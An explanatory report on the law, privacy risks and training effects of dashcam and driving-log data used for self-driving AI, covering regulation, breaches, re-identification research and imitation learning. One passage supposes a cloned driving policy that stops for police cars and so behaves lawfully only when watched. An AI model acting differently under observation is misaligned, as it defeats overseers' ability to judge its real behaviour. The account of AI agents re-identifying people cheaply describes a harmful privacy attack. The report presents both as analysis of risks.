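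China's provisions directly address pedestrians who cannot give consent. If a company needs to record people outside the car for driving safety and sends the data out of the vehicle, it must anonymize the data. It can do this by deleting images in which someone is recognizable or by obscuring faces. Under European law, a carmaker can argue that it needs unblurred faces, whereas China's rule generally requires anonymization before the video leaves the car.

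The provisions aim to do more than protect privacy. They classify exterior video that contains faces or license plates as "important data", along with geographic data about military zones and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. A foreign carmaker may therefore have to train on Chinese recordings inside China, even if its customers have agreed to let the recordings leave the country.

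Since September 2023, Article 25-2 of South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* has allowed businesses to film people in public with moving cameras if they make the filming obvious, for example with a light, a sound or a sign, and the person does not refuse. The filming must also stay within reasonable limits. The rule suits a delivery robot moving at walking pace better than a car, because a driver cannot hear a pedestrian refuse.

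Developers complained that blurring faces hides useful information, such as whether a pedestrian has seen the car. South Korean authorities have responded by allowing selected self-driving and robot developers to use unblurred video under a regulatory sandbox, a program of temporary exemptions. The developers must restrict access to the video and may not use it to identify people. This approach provides more realistic training data than China's blurring rule but carries more privacy risk, and it depends on authorities checking what developers do with the unblurred video.

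### What happens to the trained model?

Deleting an unlawful clip does not remove what a network learned from it. According to the EDPB, a European regulator may fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator may order the company to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, as long as the measure is proportionate. It can consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

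Whether the model still contains personal data partly determines what the company may do with it in the meantime. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting information about the people in its training data, directly or through its answers. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the company trained it unlawfully. The regulator can still act against the original training.

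This distinction could help developers of driving policies. A network that outputs only a steering angle and an acceleration is very unlikely to reveal a pedestrian's face in normal operation, though someone with access to its internal values might learn more. A world model, which generates video of the road, is riskier because it might reproduce a face or license plate from its training data. The legal consequences could therefore differ for two networks trained on the same unlawful clips. A company would still have to show with tests that its model is anonymous, since the EDPB does not accept a mere assertion.

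If a model does contain personal data, the EDPB expects a company that buys it to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. Some countries are stricter. Italian law, for example, forbids the use of data processed in violation of privacy rules.

Withdrawing consent has a weaker effect than proving that consent was invalid. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The company must stop using the person's clips and, unless it has another legal basis, delete them on request. It can generally keep an anonymous model it trained before the withdrawal. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly calls objections largely theoretical once the data is part of a trained model. A waiting period before training would therefore help most people more than a promise to process their objections afterward.

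American regulators have ordered companies to delete models too. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The agency had accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. In 2022, the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms trained on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built with customers' images.

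None of these cases involved a driving system. Deleting a driving system could cost far more, and could remove safety improvements from cars already on the road. A regulator might prefer to give a carmaker a deadline for retraining without the unlawful clips. But the threat of a deletion order is still useful, because a company that risks only a fine can treat it as the price of the data, whereas losing the model would take away what the company gained.

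### Access instead of ownership

The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, contains the strongest European rules about who controls a car's data. It gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate, but does not call anyone the data's owner. A car's user can obtain readily available data free of charge, in real time where relevant and technically feasible, and have the manufacturer send it to another company. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use even nonpersonal data from the car.

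The *Data Act* defines a "user" as whoever owns, rents or leases the product. A trucking company is therefore the user of its trucks, but its drivers are not users, and neither is the brother who borrows a Tesla. The drivers and the brother still have GDPR rights over data about themselves, but they cannot use the *Data Act* to take the vehicle's data to a rival developer.

The right is also limited to raw data and data prepared for use. It excludes conclusions that a manufacturer derives with substantial investment, such as a carefully labeled scene. The law excludes audiovisual content that a user records, so it is less certain to cover camera clips than speed or braking data. A recipient may not use the data to build a competing connected product, so a rival carmaker could not openly use it to develop its next car. Manufacturers can also demand protection for trade secrets. According to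 Cornelißen, Germany criticized the proposed Omnibus partly because it considered that protection too weak.

American federal law uses the word "property" for one small set of records. Under the *Driver Privacy Act of 2015*, data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. The recorder stores readings such as speed and braking from just before and during a crash. Others need the owner's consent or a legal exception to retrieve them. The exceptions include court orders, federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity.

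The law gives car owners little control over AI training data because the federal definition of event data excludes audio and video. The definition covers only what the recorder retains, so it also excludes telemetry that a connected car may send separately to its maker. An owner might have property rights in the braking data from the five seconds before a crash but not in the carmaker's 30-second video of the same crash.

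### What contracts and licenses decide

Contracts settle most other questions. A carmaker's terms determine whether it can license clips, a fleet operator's agreement with its camera supplier may give the supplier a right to reuse video, and the supplier's license sets out what a developer may do with that video. The people in the footage are usually not party to the last two agreements.

Copyright also gives collectors partial control. It can protect a video from copying, although footage recorded automatically may involve too little human creativity to qualify. Copyright does not protect facts, such as that a driver braked from 40 to 20 miles per hour in three seconds. Collectors have to rely on contracts, secrecy or technical barriers to protect those.

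Nexar (2025) released a dataset of dashcam collisions under a license that names the company as the copyright holder. Anyone may use, copy and modify the dataset for free but needs Nexar's written consent to sell it. The license provides no payment for the drivers whose cameras filmed the crashes.

Nexar's terms for using the dataset resemble privacy law. They prohibit users from trying to identify people or vehicles, even by combining the dataset with other sources, and from exploiting accident-prone individuals through unethical insurance practices. These terms can protect people who never signed anything, but enforcing them is mainly up to Nexar. A cyclist who discovered that a developer had identified her would probably have to rely on privacy law, because the contract is between Nexar and the developer.

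Another condition forbids training systems that "simulate unsafe behavior". Taken literally, this could prevent a developer from using collision videos in a simulator that teaches cars to avoid crashes. Nexar presumably wants to stop harmful systems, not safety tests. But a collector can use a single phrase in a license to restrict what developers learn from recordings, without consulting the drivers who made them.

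### Property, labor or collective control?

Giving drivers property rights over their data would let them charge for it or refuse to sell it. Drivers might also share it more widely than companies do. The same clip can train any number of systems, but a company may keep it from competitors. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that consumers who owned their data would sell it to many firms while taking their own privacy into account. In their model, this comes close to the best outcome for society.

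Street video fits this model poorly because its owner would be hard to identify. The commuter drove the car, her sister may have bought it, and 20 strangers appear in the clip. If each of these people had a veto, a company could use almost no video. If only the car's owner had a right to sell, the others would have less control than the GDPR already gives them.

One person's sale of data can also make another person's data less valuable, an effect that Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analyze in *Too Much Data* (2022). When many people behave similarly, a company that buys data from some of them can predict what the others will do, so the others have less reason to hold out for a high price. If a hundred commuters drive through the same intersection each morning, one who refuses to sell her driving data loses the payment, but the company still learns from the others how people turn there.

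Giving people ownership of their data would not fix bad consent screens either. A carmaker could add a clause to the purchase contract that transfers all rights in the data, and buyers would accept it as quickly as GM's customers accepted Smart Driver. People can withdraw consent under the GDPR, but they normally cannot take back property they have sold.

Another proposal is to treat producing data as work. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that technology companies regard user data as a free by-product, although people's contributions make AI systems valuable. Paying contributors would recognize their role and might encourage them to supply better data. Contributors could also form unions to negotiate, because one user threatening to leave has little bargaining power.

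The idea is convincing for an engineer whose employer trains an agent on her work, since the recording captures skills she is paid for. It is less convincing for a commuter who would have driven to the office anyway. The commuter's share would also be small. If Tesla paid $100 million a year to the owners of the 1.3 million vehicles that receive its self-driving software, each would get about $77.

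Payment could even damage the data. If a company paid extra for emergency braking, some drivers would brake hard on purpose, and the logs would no longer show how people normally drive. A flat monthly fee would mostly avoid that problem, but it would pay the same for useful and useless recordings and, like the braking bonus, would pay the cyclist nothing.

Collective control gives a group a say over how a company uses data, instead of giving each person their own data to sell. Salomé Viljoen makes a theoretical case for it in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), arguing that companies value data largely because it reveals patterns among people, so one person's choice to share data affects others. This applies closely to behavioral logs, since logs shared by an accountant's colleagues could also reveal how the accountant works.

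A drivers' cooperative could negotiate with a camera supplier about deletion dates, payment and a ban on use by insurers. A city could demand similar terms from companies that operate test vehicles on its streets, which would give pedestrians some representation. But a majority of drivers might accept recording that a minority strongly opposes. Someone also has to pay the people who negotiate and check compliance, and a collector could buy recordings elsewhere if the terms were too demanding.

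Collective control suits these recordings better than individual ownership, because a clip rarely concerns only one person and one person's refusal has almost no effect on training. Paying people for data as labor makes most sense at work, where an existing union or works council can negotiate. People still need individual rights under both approaches, since a cyclist who appears in a clip should be able to have it deleted without a group's approval.

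### What contributors get

A few dashcam networks reward drivers, typically with cryptocurrency. Hivemapper, an American company that builds street maps from dashcam images, gives drivers a token called HONEY. The amount depends partly on where they drive and how useful the images are, so a commuter who films the same road every day may earn less than someone who covers an area that is rarely filmed.

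Contributors' earnings are hard to state because they are paid in tokens, whose price can change. A driver who receives 100 tokens in a week earns $2 if each is worth two cents and $10 if each is worth ten. The driver also has to buy a compatible camera, and at $3 a week it would take more than three years to recover the cost of a $500 device. The payments may please people who would drive anyway, but they are too small to replace a wage.

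NATIX, a German company, offers Tesla owners a device that plugs into the car and uploads video from its built-in cameras. Owners earn tokens for this footage, which Tesla says it never receives. The device gives them control over it, including the option to supply it to a competitor of Tesla.

Paying drivers in tokens for street video does not solve the problem of consent, and the people they film still get nothing. In *Ryneš*, a 2014 case about a home security camera, the EU's highest court held that a person who continuously films a public space cannot rely on the exception for purely household activities in the GDPR's predecessor. A driver who uploads street video for payment has an even weaker claim to that exception, and may share legal responsibility for the recording with the network.

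## Can the recordings be made anonymous and kept from other uses?

A driving log without a name can still identify one person, because hardly anyone else makes the same trips at the same times. Linking supposedly anonymous data to a particular person is called re-identification. Companies can make it harder by blurring, cutting or averaging the recordings, but this can also remove information that developers need for training.

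How much anonymity helps depends on the harm. A leaked clip can expose someone's private life, for example by showing the inside of their garage. An insurer, an employer or the police can use a recording against the person in it. This is called secondary use, because the company collected the data for a different purpose. Large collections of clips also create a lasting record of public places, which lets someone look up what happened on a street last Tuesday. Blurring faces reduces the exposure of people's private lives, but it doesn't stop anyone from searching that record.

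### Two parking places and a random ID

Tesla's trip logs carried a random ID instead of the vehicle identification number, but the ID could stay the same for weeks, as Stumpf reported in 2022. Suppose a carmaker stores a car's GPS positions under one such ID for three weeks. The positions show the car at one spot on 19 of 21 nights and in a hospital's staff parking lot on 14 of 15 working days.

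If the car spends each night in the driveway of a single-family house, that location alone identifies the household. If it parks in the garage of an apartment building with 80 cars, its commute to the hospital narrows the choice. Suppose one in 200 cars in the city commutes there. Among the other 79 cars in the garage, the expected number that also commute there is 79/200, or about 0.4, and the chance that none of them does is 0.995⁷⁹, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that neighbors' workplaces are unrelated, although hospital staff may well live near each other. A third regular stop, such as a nursery school, would narrow the choice further. A property register or the hospital's website may then supply a name, which would link every other trip under that ID to that person.

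In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that a later study of country-scale datasets found up to 93%. So someone who already knows where a person was at four different times can probably find that person's record. Naming a stranger is harder. In 2007, John Krumm inferred the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and looked up the addresses in a phone directory, but could name only about 5% of them.

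AI agents have made that work much easier. Thees and colleagues recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers try to identify them, and simulated three weeks of phone positions around their real homes and workplaces. One agent found where the positions clustered at night and during the day. Others looked up the addresses, checked a building register to see whether the home was a single-family house, and searched directories, employers' websites and social media for a matching person.

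The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 people and named one person wrongly. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average, so trying this on 10,000 cars would cost about $22,400. The sample was small, and employers' websites listed 33 of the participants by name, so the success rate may not apply elsewhere. But the low price weakens the argument that nobody would bother to identify an ordinary commuter.

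A company could try to make GPS recordings anonymous by giving every trip a new ID. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (Ströbl and Kapp, 2025) tested this protection on two sets of real trips, including 1,408 by 74 people in Berlin. The software assigned two trips to the same person if one ended where the other soon began and nobody else had arrived there in the meantime. It then grouped trips by likely home, inferred from morning departures and evening returns. The risk of re-identification was significant, especially for people who often went where few others did. Cutting 100 to 300 meters off both ends of each trip did not reliably prevent re-identification.

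### Recognizing drivers by how they brake

Even without location data, a log shows how a person drives. In *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues tested whether that is enough to tell people apart. Fifteen volunteers drove the same 2009 sedan through a set of parking-lot maneuvers and then around a 50-mile loop near Seattle, while a laptop logged signals from the car's internal network. The researchers trained software on 90% of each person's driving and tested whether it could identify the driver in the remaining 10%. Random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time.

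| Signals used | Correct, first 5 miles on the road | Correct, all driving |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | 18% | 31% |
| Steering angle | 65% | 87% |
| Brake pedal | 87% | 100% |
| All sensors | 100% | 100% |

The researchers mostly trained and tested the software on parts of the same drive, which makes the task easier. When they recorded one of the drivers on other days and roads, accuracy was still 91%. But the software could only choose from the drivers in its training data, and it found no convincing match after the researchers removed that driver.

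Later work used other signals but often involved small groups. *Mobile IMUs Reveal Driver's Identity From Vehicle Turns* (2017) uses motion sensors and focuses on turns, because braking often depends on the car in front. A review, *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), cites 97% accuracy from raw vehicle signals. One of the two datasets in *TEMPEST* (2026) covers 45 truck drivers, all on the same route in the same vehicle.

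*A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), which introduces a dataset of this kind, argues that nobody could identify its volunteers without a large database of drivers and their habits, and that anyone who had such a database would not need the dataset. This argument is convincing for a stranger who downloads the data, but less so for a fleet operator that knows its 30 drivers or an insurer that knows the two people in a household. Enev and colleagues imagine an insurer that cancels a mother's policy after detecting her son driving her car at night, when the policy does not cover him.

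Removing the GPS positions may not hide the route either. *CANTraj* (2026) is about recovering a car's path from its internal signals during everyday driving. Speed and steering data give the direction of each turn and the distance to the next, and a long sequence of turns may match only a few routes on a map.

According to the 2024 review, smoothing, filtering and averaging the signals make both driver identification and route reconstruction less accurate. But training a policy by imitation requires data on how sharply the driver braked and when, which smoothing removes. Researchers who want to keep that detail can use agreements instead. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, participants are paid, their identifiers are replaced with scrambled codes, and users are forbidden to re-identify them. Some risk remains, according to the dataset's documentation.

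### Tesla's labelers and customers' clips

A company's own staff can expose people without re-identifying them. Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of employees shared invasive videos and images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The National published Reuters' April 2023 investigation as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*. Tesla had hired hundreds of people to label objects in such recordings for training, and some of them shared clips to relieve boredom.

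One former employee described a video of a naked man approaching a car. Another said a clip of a speeding Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle spread quickly around an office in California. Others said they could see into customers' garages, and that people posted distinctive things they saw there.

Tesla had promised its customers that these recordings were anonymous, but seven of the people Reuters interviewed described software that showed them where a clip was recorded. An employee who saw the inside of a garage and its location could probably find out who lived there without knowing the owner's name.

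Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees, and more than a dozen agreed to talk, all anonymously. Some said they had seen colleagues share clips only for legitimate work. Reuters could not obtain any of the images, or establish how widespread the improper sharing was or whether it continued. The separate accounts make it likely that improper sharing happened in parts of the company, but they don't show how many customers it affected.

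An owner filed a proposed class action that April. Tesla asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that he had alleged no facts to show that anyone had improperly accessed or shared data from his car, according to Law360. An owner would struggle to supply such facts if Tesla does not link the clips to cars. In October 2023, a magistrate judge sent the claims of a Tesla customer and his minor son to arbitration (Law360, *Tesla Owner, Minor Son Ordered To Arbitrate Claims Over Vehicle Video Access*, 2023). Arbitration is usually private, so it may never produce a public finding.

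### The Nexar breach

In September 2025, 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into 'Virtual CCTV Cameras.' Then Hackers Got In* reported that a hacker had gained access to terabytes of video from Nexar dashcams. The hacker gave the reporter, Joseph Cox, a few dozen clips as proof. The breach was almost certainly real, because Nexar fixed the flaw after Cox contacted the company, and its chief technology officer said the recordings were users' private backups.

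Each Nexar dashcam contained a digital key for uploading its own video, but the key also gave access to everyone else's, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025). A hacker found more than 130 terabytes of data and said breaking in took about two hours. The clips showed a parent soothing a baby, a driver on a video call and the faces of people who appeared to be rideshare passengers. In KJZZ's *A hacker accessed Nexar dash camera videos* (2025), Cox said another security researcher claimed to have warned Nexar roughly a week earlier.

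Nexar also publishes a map of recent dashcam images with faces and license plates blurred. The hacker noticed an image on the map from a car heading toward CIA headquarters, then found the same user's unblurred video among the backups. Blurring the published copies did not protect that driver once the hacker had access to the originals. Meta's exposure of its employees' recordings was a similar failure of access control, though that data stayed inside the company.

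Three Nexar users told Cox that they didn't know about the public map. Nexar replied that users either opt in or can opt out, depending on where they live. Users who don't know about the map have no reason to opt out.

### What blurring costs, and what it leaves visible

Blurring faces barely affects some kinds of training. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a standard photo collection and trained networks to recognize the main object in each picture. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Most of those objects were not people, so a developer training a driving system might lose more accuracy.

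*Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023), by Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth, tested tasks closer to driving, such as detecting people and vehicles in street scenes. Hiding whole bodies with traditional methods such as blurring reduced accuracy substantially, but replacing faces with realistic artificial ones had very little effect. Neither study trained a policy to copy a driver. If a driver slows down because a pedestrian is looking at a phone, an artificial face that looks straight ahead would hide the reason and might teach the policy something false.

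Blurring also fails to hide what kind of person is in the picture. For *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025), Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues searched about 25.2 million de-identified Nexar images of New York for groups that the authorities might want to find. Labeling examples of food trucks took four hours, training a detector took 44, and searching the entire collection on a single graphics processor took 36. At a strict setting, 90% of the detector's results in a test were correct, but it missed half of the trucks.

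The researchers also asked an existing AI model to find cyclists with a box on their back, and mapped where food delivery workers gathered at lunchtime. About 70% of those detections were correct. Around three quarters of New York's mobile food vendors have no permit, so the police could use such a map to decide where to issue fines without recognizing any faces.

The median distance from a recorded food-truck violation to the nearest confident detection was 127 feet. This doesn't establish that a camera caught the vendor who was fined, since a busy vending area would produce nearby detections anyway. But the experiment does show that someone with modest equipment can turn blurred images into a map of where a group works. Nexar has since started to blur pedestrians' whole bodies, which would not hide a food truck. Franchi and colleagues say this blurring makes some crowded images less useful.

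### Keeping the details in the car

Trimming the start and end of each trip hides some visits to homes and workplaces, but it also removes examples of parking and pulling out of a driveway. Tesla once needed such examples. Former employees told Reuters that its cars had difficulty backing out of garages, so the company asked labelers to mark objects in videos recorded inside garages.

Another option is to process the recording in the vehicle and send only the result. A car could report that a lane line has moved without uploading the video. The company then has no video to leak, but its engineers cannot go back to the video to label something new.

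Adding random errors to the reported positions offers less protection than it appears to. *Protecting Vehicle Location Privacy with Contextually-Driven Synthetic Location Generation* (2024) explains that an attacker can use speed limits, traffic and a car's earlier positions to rule out impossible locations, such as one the car could only have reached at 200 miles per hour. Combining many people's positions into totals can also fail to protect them. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017), an attacker who knew about earlier totals for the same group could tell with high accuracy whether a particular commuter was in it, at least in groups of up to 100.

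In federated learning, each car downloads the current policy, trains it on its own trips and sends back only the changes to the network. A server averages the changes from many cars. This suits imitation fairly well because logs of manual driving need no hand labeling. But every car needs enough computing power for training, and engineers cannot watch a clip to find out why the policy learned something odd. The changes can also reveal the data behind them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu et al., 2019) showed that training images can be reconstructed from such changes.

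Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. If M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results, then:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

P is a probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 8, it can make a result almost 3,000 times more likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. Practical versions also allow a tiny probability that the limit does not hold.

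To achieve this, the developer typically caps each example's influence during training and adds random noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Martín Abadi and colleagues, 2016) reports how this affected a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was 98.3% without protection, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. Driving is much harder than reading digits, and the examples that matter most, such as a tire in the road, are rare. Limiting each example's influence may make these rare ones harder to learn from.

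The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. A commuter may contribute hundreds of clips, and protecting each clip separately gives the commuter much weaker protection. To limit the clips' combined influence, Tesla would have to know which ones came from the same car, but it promises not to keep that link. Federated learning avoids this conflict because each car can combine its own trips before sending anything, but it does not help a pedestrian filmed by hundreds of different cars.

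### Police and other new users

Police can obtain vehicle data even if the company collected it for another purpose. After a Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas in January 2025, Tesla reconstructed the driver's journey and shared the data with investigators, according to ABC News' *Tesla data helped police after Las Vegas truck explosion*. Few people would object to that use, but the same kind of data could also be used to trace the journey of a driver who had only attended a protest.

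Police can still get footage that stays in the car. In 2024, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Oakland police had sought at least three times to tow parked Teslas because their cameras might have recorded a crime. Tesla does not receive this footage, so the police sought the cars themselves. *Wiretaps On Wheels* (2022), a report by STOP, a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, warns that exceptions in American law can let police search a car, or obtain data from a company, without a warrant. In its robotaxi notice, Tesla reserves the right to give authorities information as the law requires "or when otherwise appropriate".

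Dashcam networks could let the police search images from many cars at once. One Nexar product lets customers choose a place and scroll back through earlier images of it. 404 Media reported that an internal document the hacker obtained listed the New York Police Department among the organizations with access. The department said it had no formal relationship with Nexar and had not bought data from the company, but did not say whether it had an informal relationship.

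Flock Safety, which runs a network of license plate cameras, planned to go further. *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance network* (Constantin, 2026) describes a leaked presentation that proposed using Nexar dashcams in rideshare cars to scan license plates without telling passengers. *According To Leaked Pitch, Flock Cameras Were Once Nearly Put In Ubers And Lyfts* (Wieland, 2026) points out that no federal law would have prevented it. This was a plan, and Flock had said in 2025 that it had no integration with Nexar. If it had gone ahead, cameras that drivers bought for evidence after a crash would have tracked other people's cars. The sale of GM drivers' records to insurers was also a secondary use, but GM at least had a contract with the people it harmed.

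### When short, unlinked clips are safe

Carmakers reply that fleet learning does not require them to track individual drivers. Tesla says the fleet data it reviews is "not linked to you or your vehicle", and its clips last at most 30 seconds. Without an ID linking a car's clips, nobody can see where it spends its days and nights.

This argument works well for a clip from a busy road. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 400 meters in 30 seconds, and thousands of people may drive the same stretch every day. A clip that begins on a cul-de-sac with six houses reveals far more. Exact times and positions can also make it possible to reconnect clips, because two recordings made a minute apart on an empty road probably come from the same car.

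A developer can often remove these details without losing much. Training a policy to copy how a commuter steers around a tire requires data on how the car moved relative to the road and where the route goes next, but usually not the address or the date. The carmaker could convert positions to distances from the start of the clip, discard clips recorded near places where the car regularly parks, and blur faces before any employee sees the video. Maps of local driving habits are an exception, since they are useless without locations.

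Unlinking clips from the cars that recorded them protects least against a lasting record of public places. Someone who wants to know which food vendors were on a corner last Tuesday can search by place and time without knowing which car recorded the clip. To prevent that search, the company must remove the place and time or delete the clips after training. A carmaker that wants to reuse old footage for its next network has a reason to keep the clips with their place and time.

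## Do trained systems pick up bad human habits?

An inherited habit is an undesirable human behavior that a policy shows because the behavior was common in its training demonstrations. A clip of a commuter rolling through a stop sign, for instance, gives a policy trained on it an example of doing that. Blurring faces in the clip hides who was there but leaves the driving unchanged.

A car can roll through an intersection for reasons other than copying bad drivers. Engineers sometimes program a car to break a rule the way people do, and a policy can drive badly because it copied good drivers without having the information they had. A passenger might not notice any difference, so finding the cause takes other evidence, such as a defect report or a controlled test.

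### Copying what most drivers do

Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Elluswamy, citing data Tesla had analyzed, said only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. If so, the car would stop in 5,000 of a million clips of drivers at stop signs.

Behavior cloning trains a policy to match those clips, regardless of whether the drivers obeyed the law. Suppose the drivers who roll through slow to 4 miles per hour on average. With 0.5% of drivers stopping fully, a policy trained on squared error to predict the car's lowest speed would minimize its error by predicting 0.995 × 4 + 0.005 × 0 = 3.98 miles per hour, which is a rolling stop. A policy trained on cross-entropy to choose between "stop" and "roll" would learn to give "stop" a probability of 0.5%. If it sampled from those probabilities, it would stop at one sign in 200 on average. If it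 always took the likelier option, it would never stop, and so would obey the law less often than the drivers it copied.

The same arithmetic filters out rare mistakes. If one driver in a hundred drifts toward the shoulder while reading a message, staying in the lane is still by far the most likely action. A cloned policy can therefore avoid many errors that individual drivers make but still repeat the ones that nearly everyone makes.

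A trained system learns from how often people do something in similar situations, so an overall percentage can hide a more specific habit. If drivers make full stops more often when a police car is waiting at the corner, a policy trained on their driving could learn to stop for police cars. It would then appear to obey the law in situations where someone was checking.

The same problem arises outside driving. Suppose 95 of 100 office workers dismiss a security warning without reading it. An agent trained on their screen recordings would learn to dismiss it too, and the recordings would show that something was wrong only if a breach followed within the same clip.

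Elluswamy's figure of 0.5% depends heavily on what counts as a stop. A car creeping forward at half a mile per hour has not strictly stopped, but most police officers would accept it as a stop. Tesla also had an interest in a low number, because it makes a rule that regulators had enforced against the company look far removed from how people ordinarily drive. But the argument holds even if the true figure is much higher. If 60% of drivers rolled through, a policy that always chose the more likely option would still roll through every time.

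Elon Musk said during the same test drive that version 12 of Tesla's software had no line of code telling it to stop at a stop sign and learned from videos recorded by Tesla cars. According to Kothari, he also said that Tesla had artificially trained it to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. At one intersection, the car still slowed, crossed the painted line and continued without stopping. The special training may have weakened the habit of rolling through stop signs without removing it, but one intersection is not enough to rule out that the car misjudged the sign or the line.

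The system did better in later tests, which Tesla ran between June and November 2025. Trained safety drivers supervised FSD (Supervised) on fixed routes through six European cities, and the car passed a test if the driver did not have to take over to keep it safe or prevent a traffic violation. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or about 93%. If it had stopped as rarely as Elluswamy's drivers, it would have made only about 14 full stops in 2,707 attempts, so it was clearly not just copying what most drivers do.

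Stop signs were still among its weaker results. It passed more than 99% of tests at intersections and crosswalks. The 191 failures at stop signs may include cases where the car did not detect the sign, so they are not a count of rolling stops. The safety drivers may also have let a very slow roll pass.

### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

Teslas had rolled through stop signs before, for a different reason. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla introduced it on October 20, 2020, in a software release for a limited group testing FSD Beta, as the system was then called.

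The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection, have a good enough view, and be at an intersection where every road had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. A habit learned from thousands of drivers would be very unlikely to have such explicit conditions or a cutoff at exactly 5.6 miles per hour.

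Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* explains that a wireless update switched the function off.

The engineers may well have had human drivers in mind when they wrote the function, so a car can pick up a common habit from its designers as well as from its training data. But the engineers' decision was in the code, where someone could find and reverse it. Musk said that version 11 of the software contained more than 300,000 lines of code for controlling the car, and version 12 basically none. If version 12 rolls through a stop sign because drivers in its training clips did, no single line of code produces that behavior.

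### Good drivers, badly copied

A policy can also fail when the people it copied did nothing wrong. One reason is covariate shift, in which small errors lead the policy into unfamiliar situations. Another is causal confusion, in which the policy bases its action on something that accompanies the human's action instead of on what caused that action.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When that policy drives, it fails to brake because it relies on a light that comes on only after it brakes. A policy trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

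The researchers tested the idea by adding a record of the previous action to a policy's input, for example as a number on the screen of an Atari game. Policies with this record performed worse when they played. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in policies tested in a driving simulator. The cloned policies sometimes stopped and would not start again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays still a moment later. No driver in the recordings had this habit, although a passenger might mistake it for a timid driver's.

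Missing information causes similar trouble. For example, a driver may see a cyclist over a hedge and slow down, while the car's camera is too low to see the cyclist. A policy trained on many such clips may slow for no visible reason, or it may learn to ignore hedges because most have nobody behind them.

Clémence Grislain and colleagues built IGDrivSim (2024), a benchmark for studying this gap between what the human saw and what the policy can see. It runs on Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The researchers restricted the policy's view of the scene while training it to match the human driver, who had no such restriction. The gap made it harder for the policy to learn to drive safely and effectively. Because the researchers created the gap themselves, they could isolate missing information as a cause, which is almost impossible with a commercial system on a public road. The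 experiment does not show how large the gap is in any car on sale.

### Tesla's request to keep up with traffic

Speeding is the most contested example, and a single car could speed for several reasons. In its application for European approval, Tesla asked for an exemption that would let FSD (Supervised) deliberately exceed the speed limit it had detected in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic, as many drivers do by habit.

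Tesla's main justification is that the detected limit can be wrong. If the car misses a sign and assumes a limit of 50 kilometers per hour where the limit is 80, the speed of other traffic is evidence of the mistake. Driving at 50 there could also be dangerous, because faster traffic would come up behind the car.

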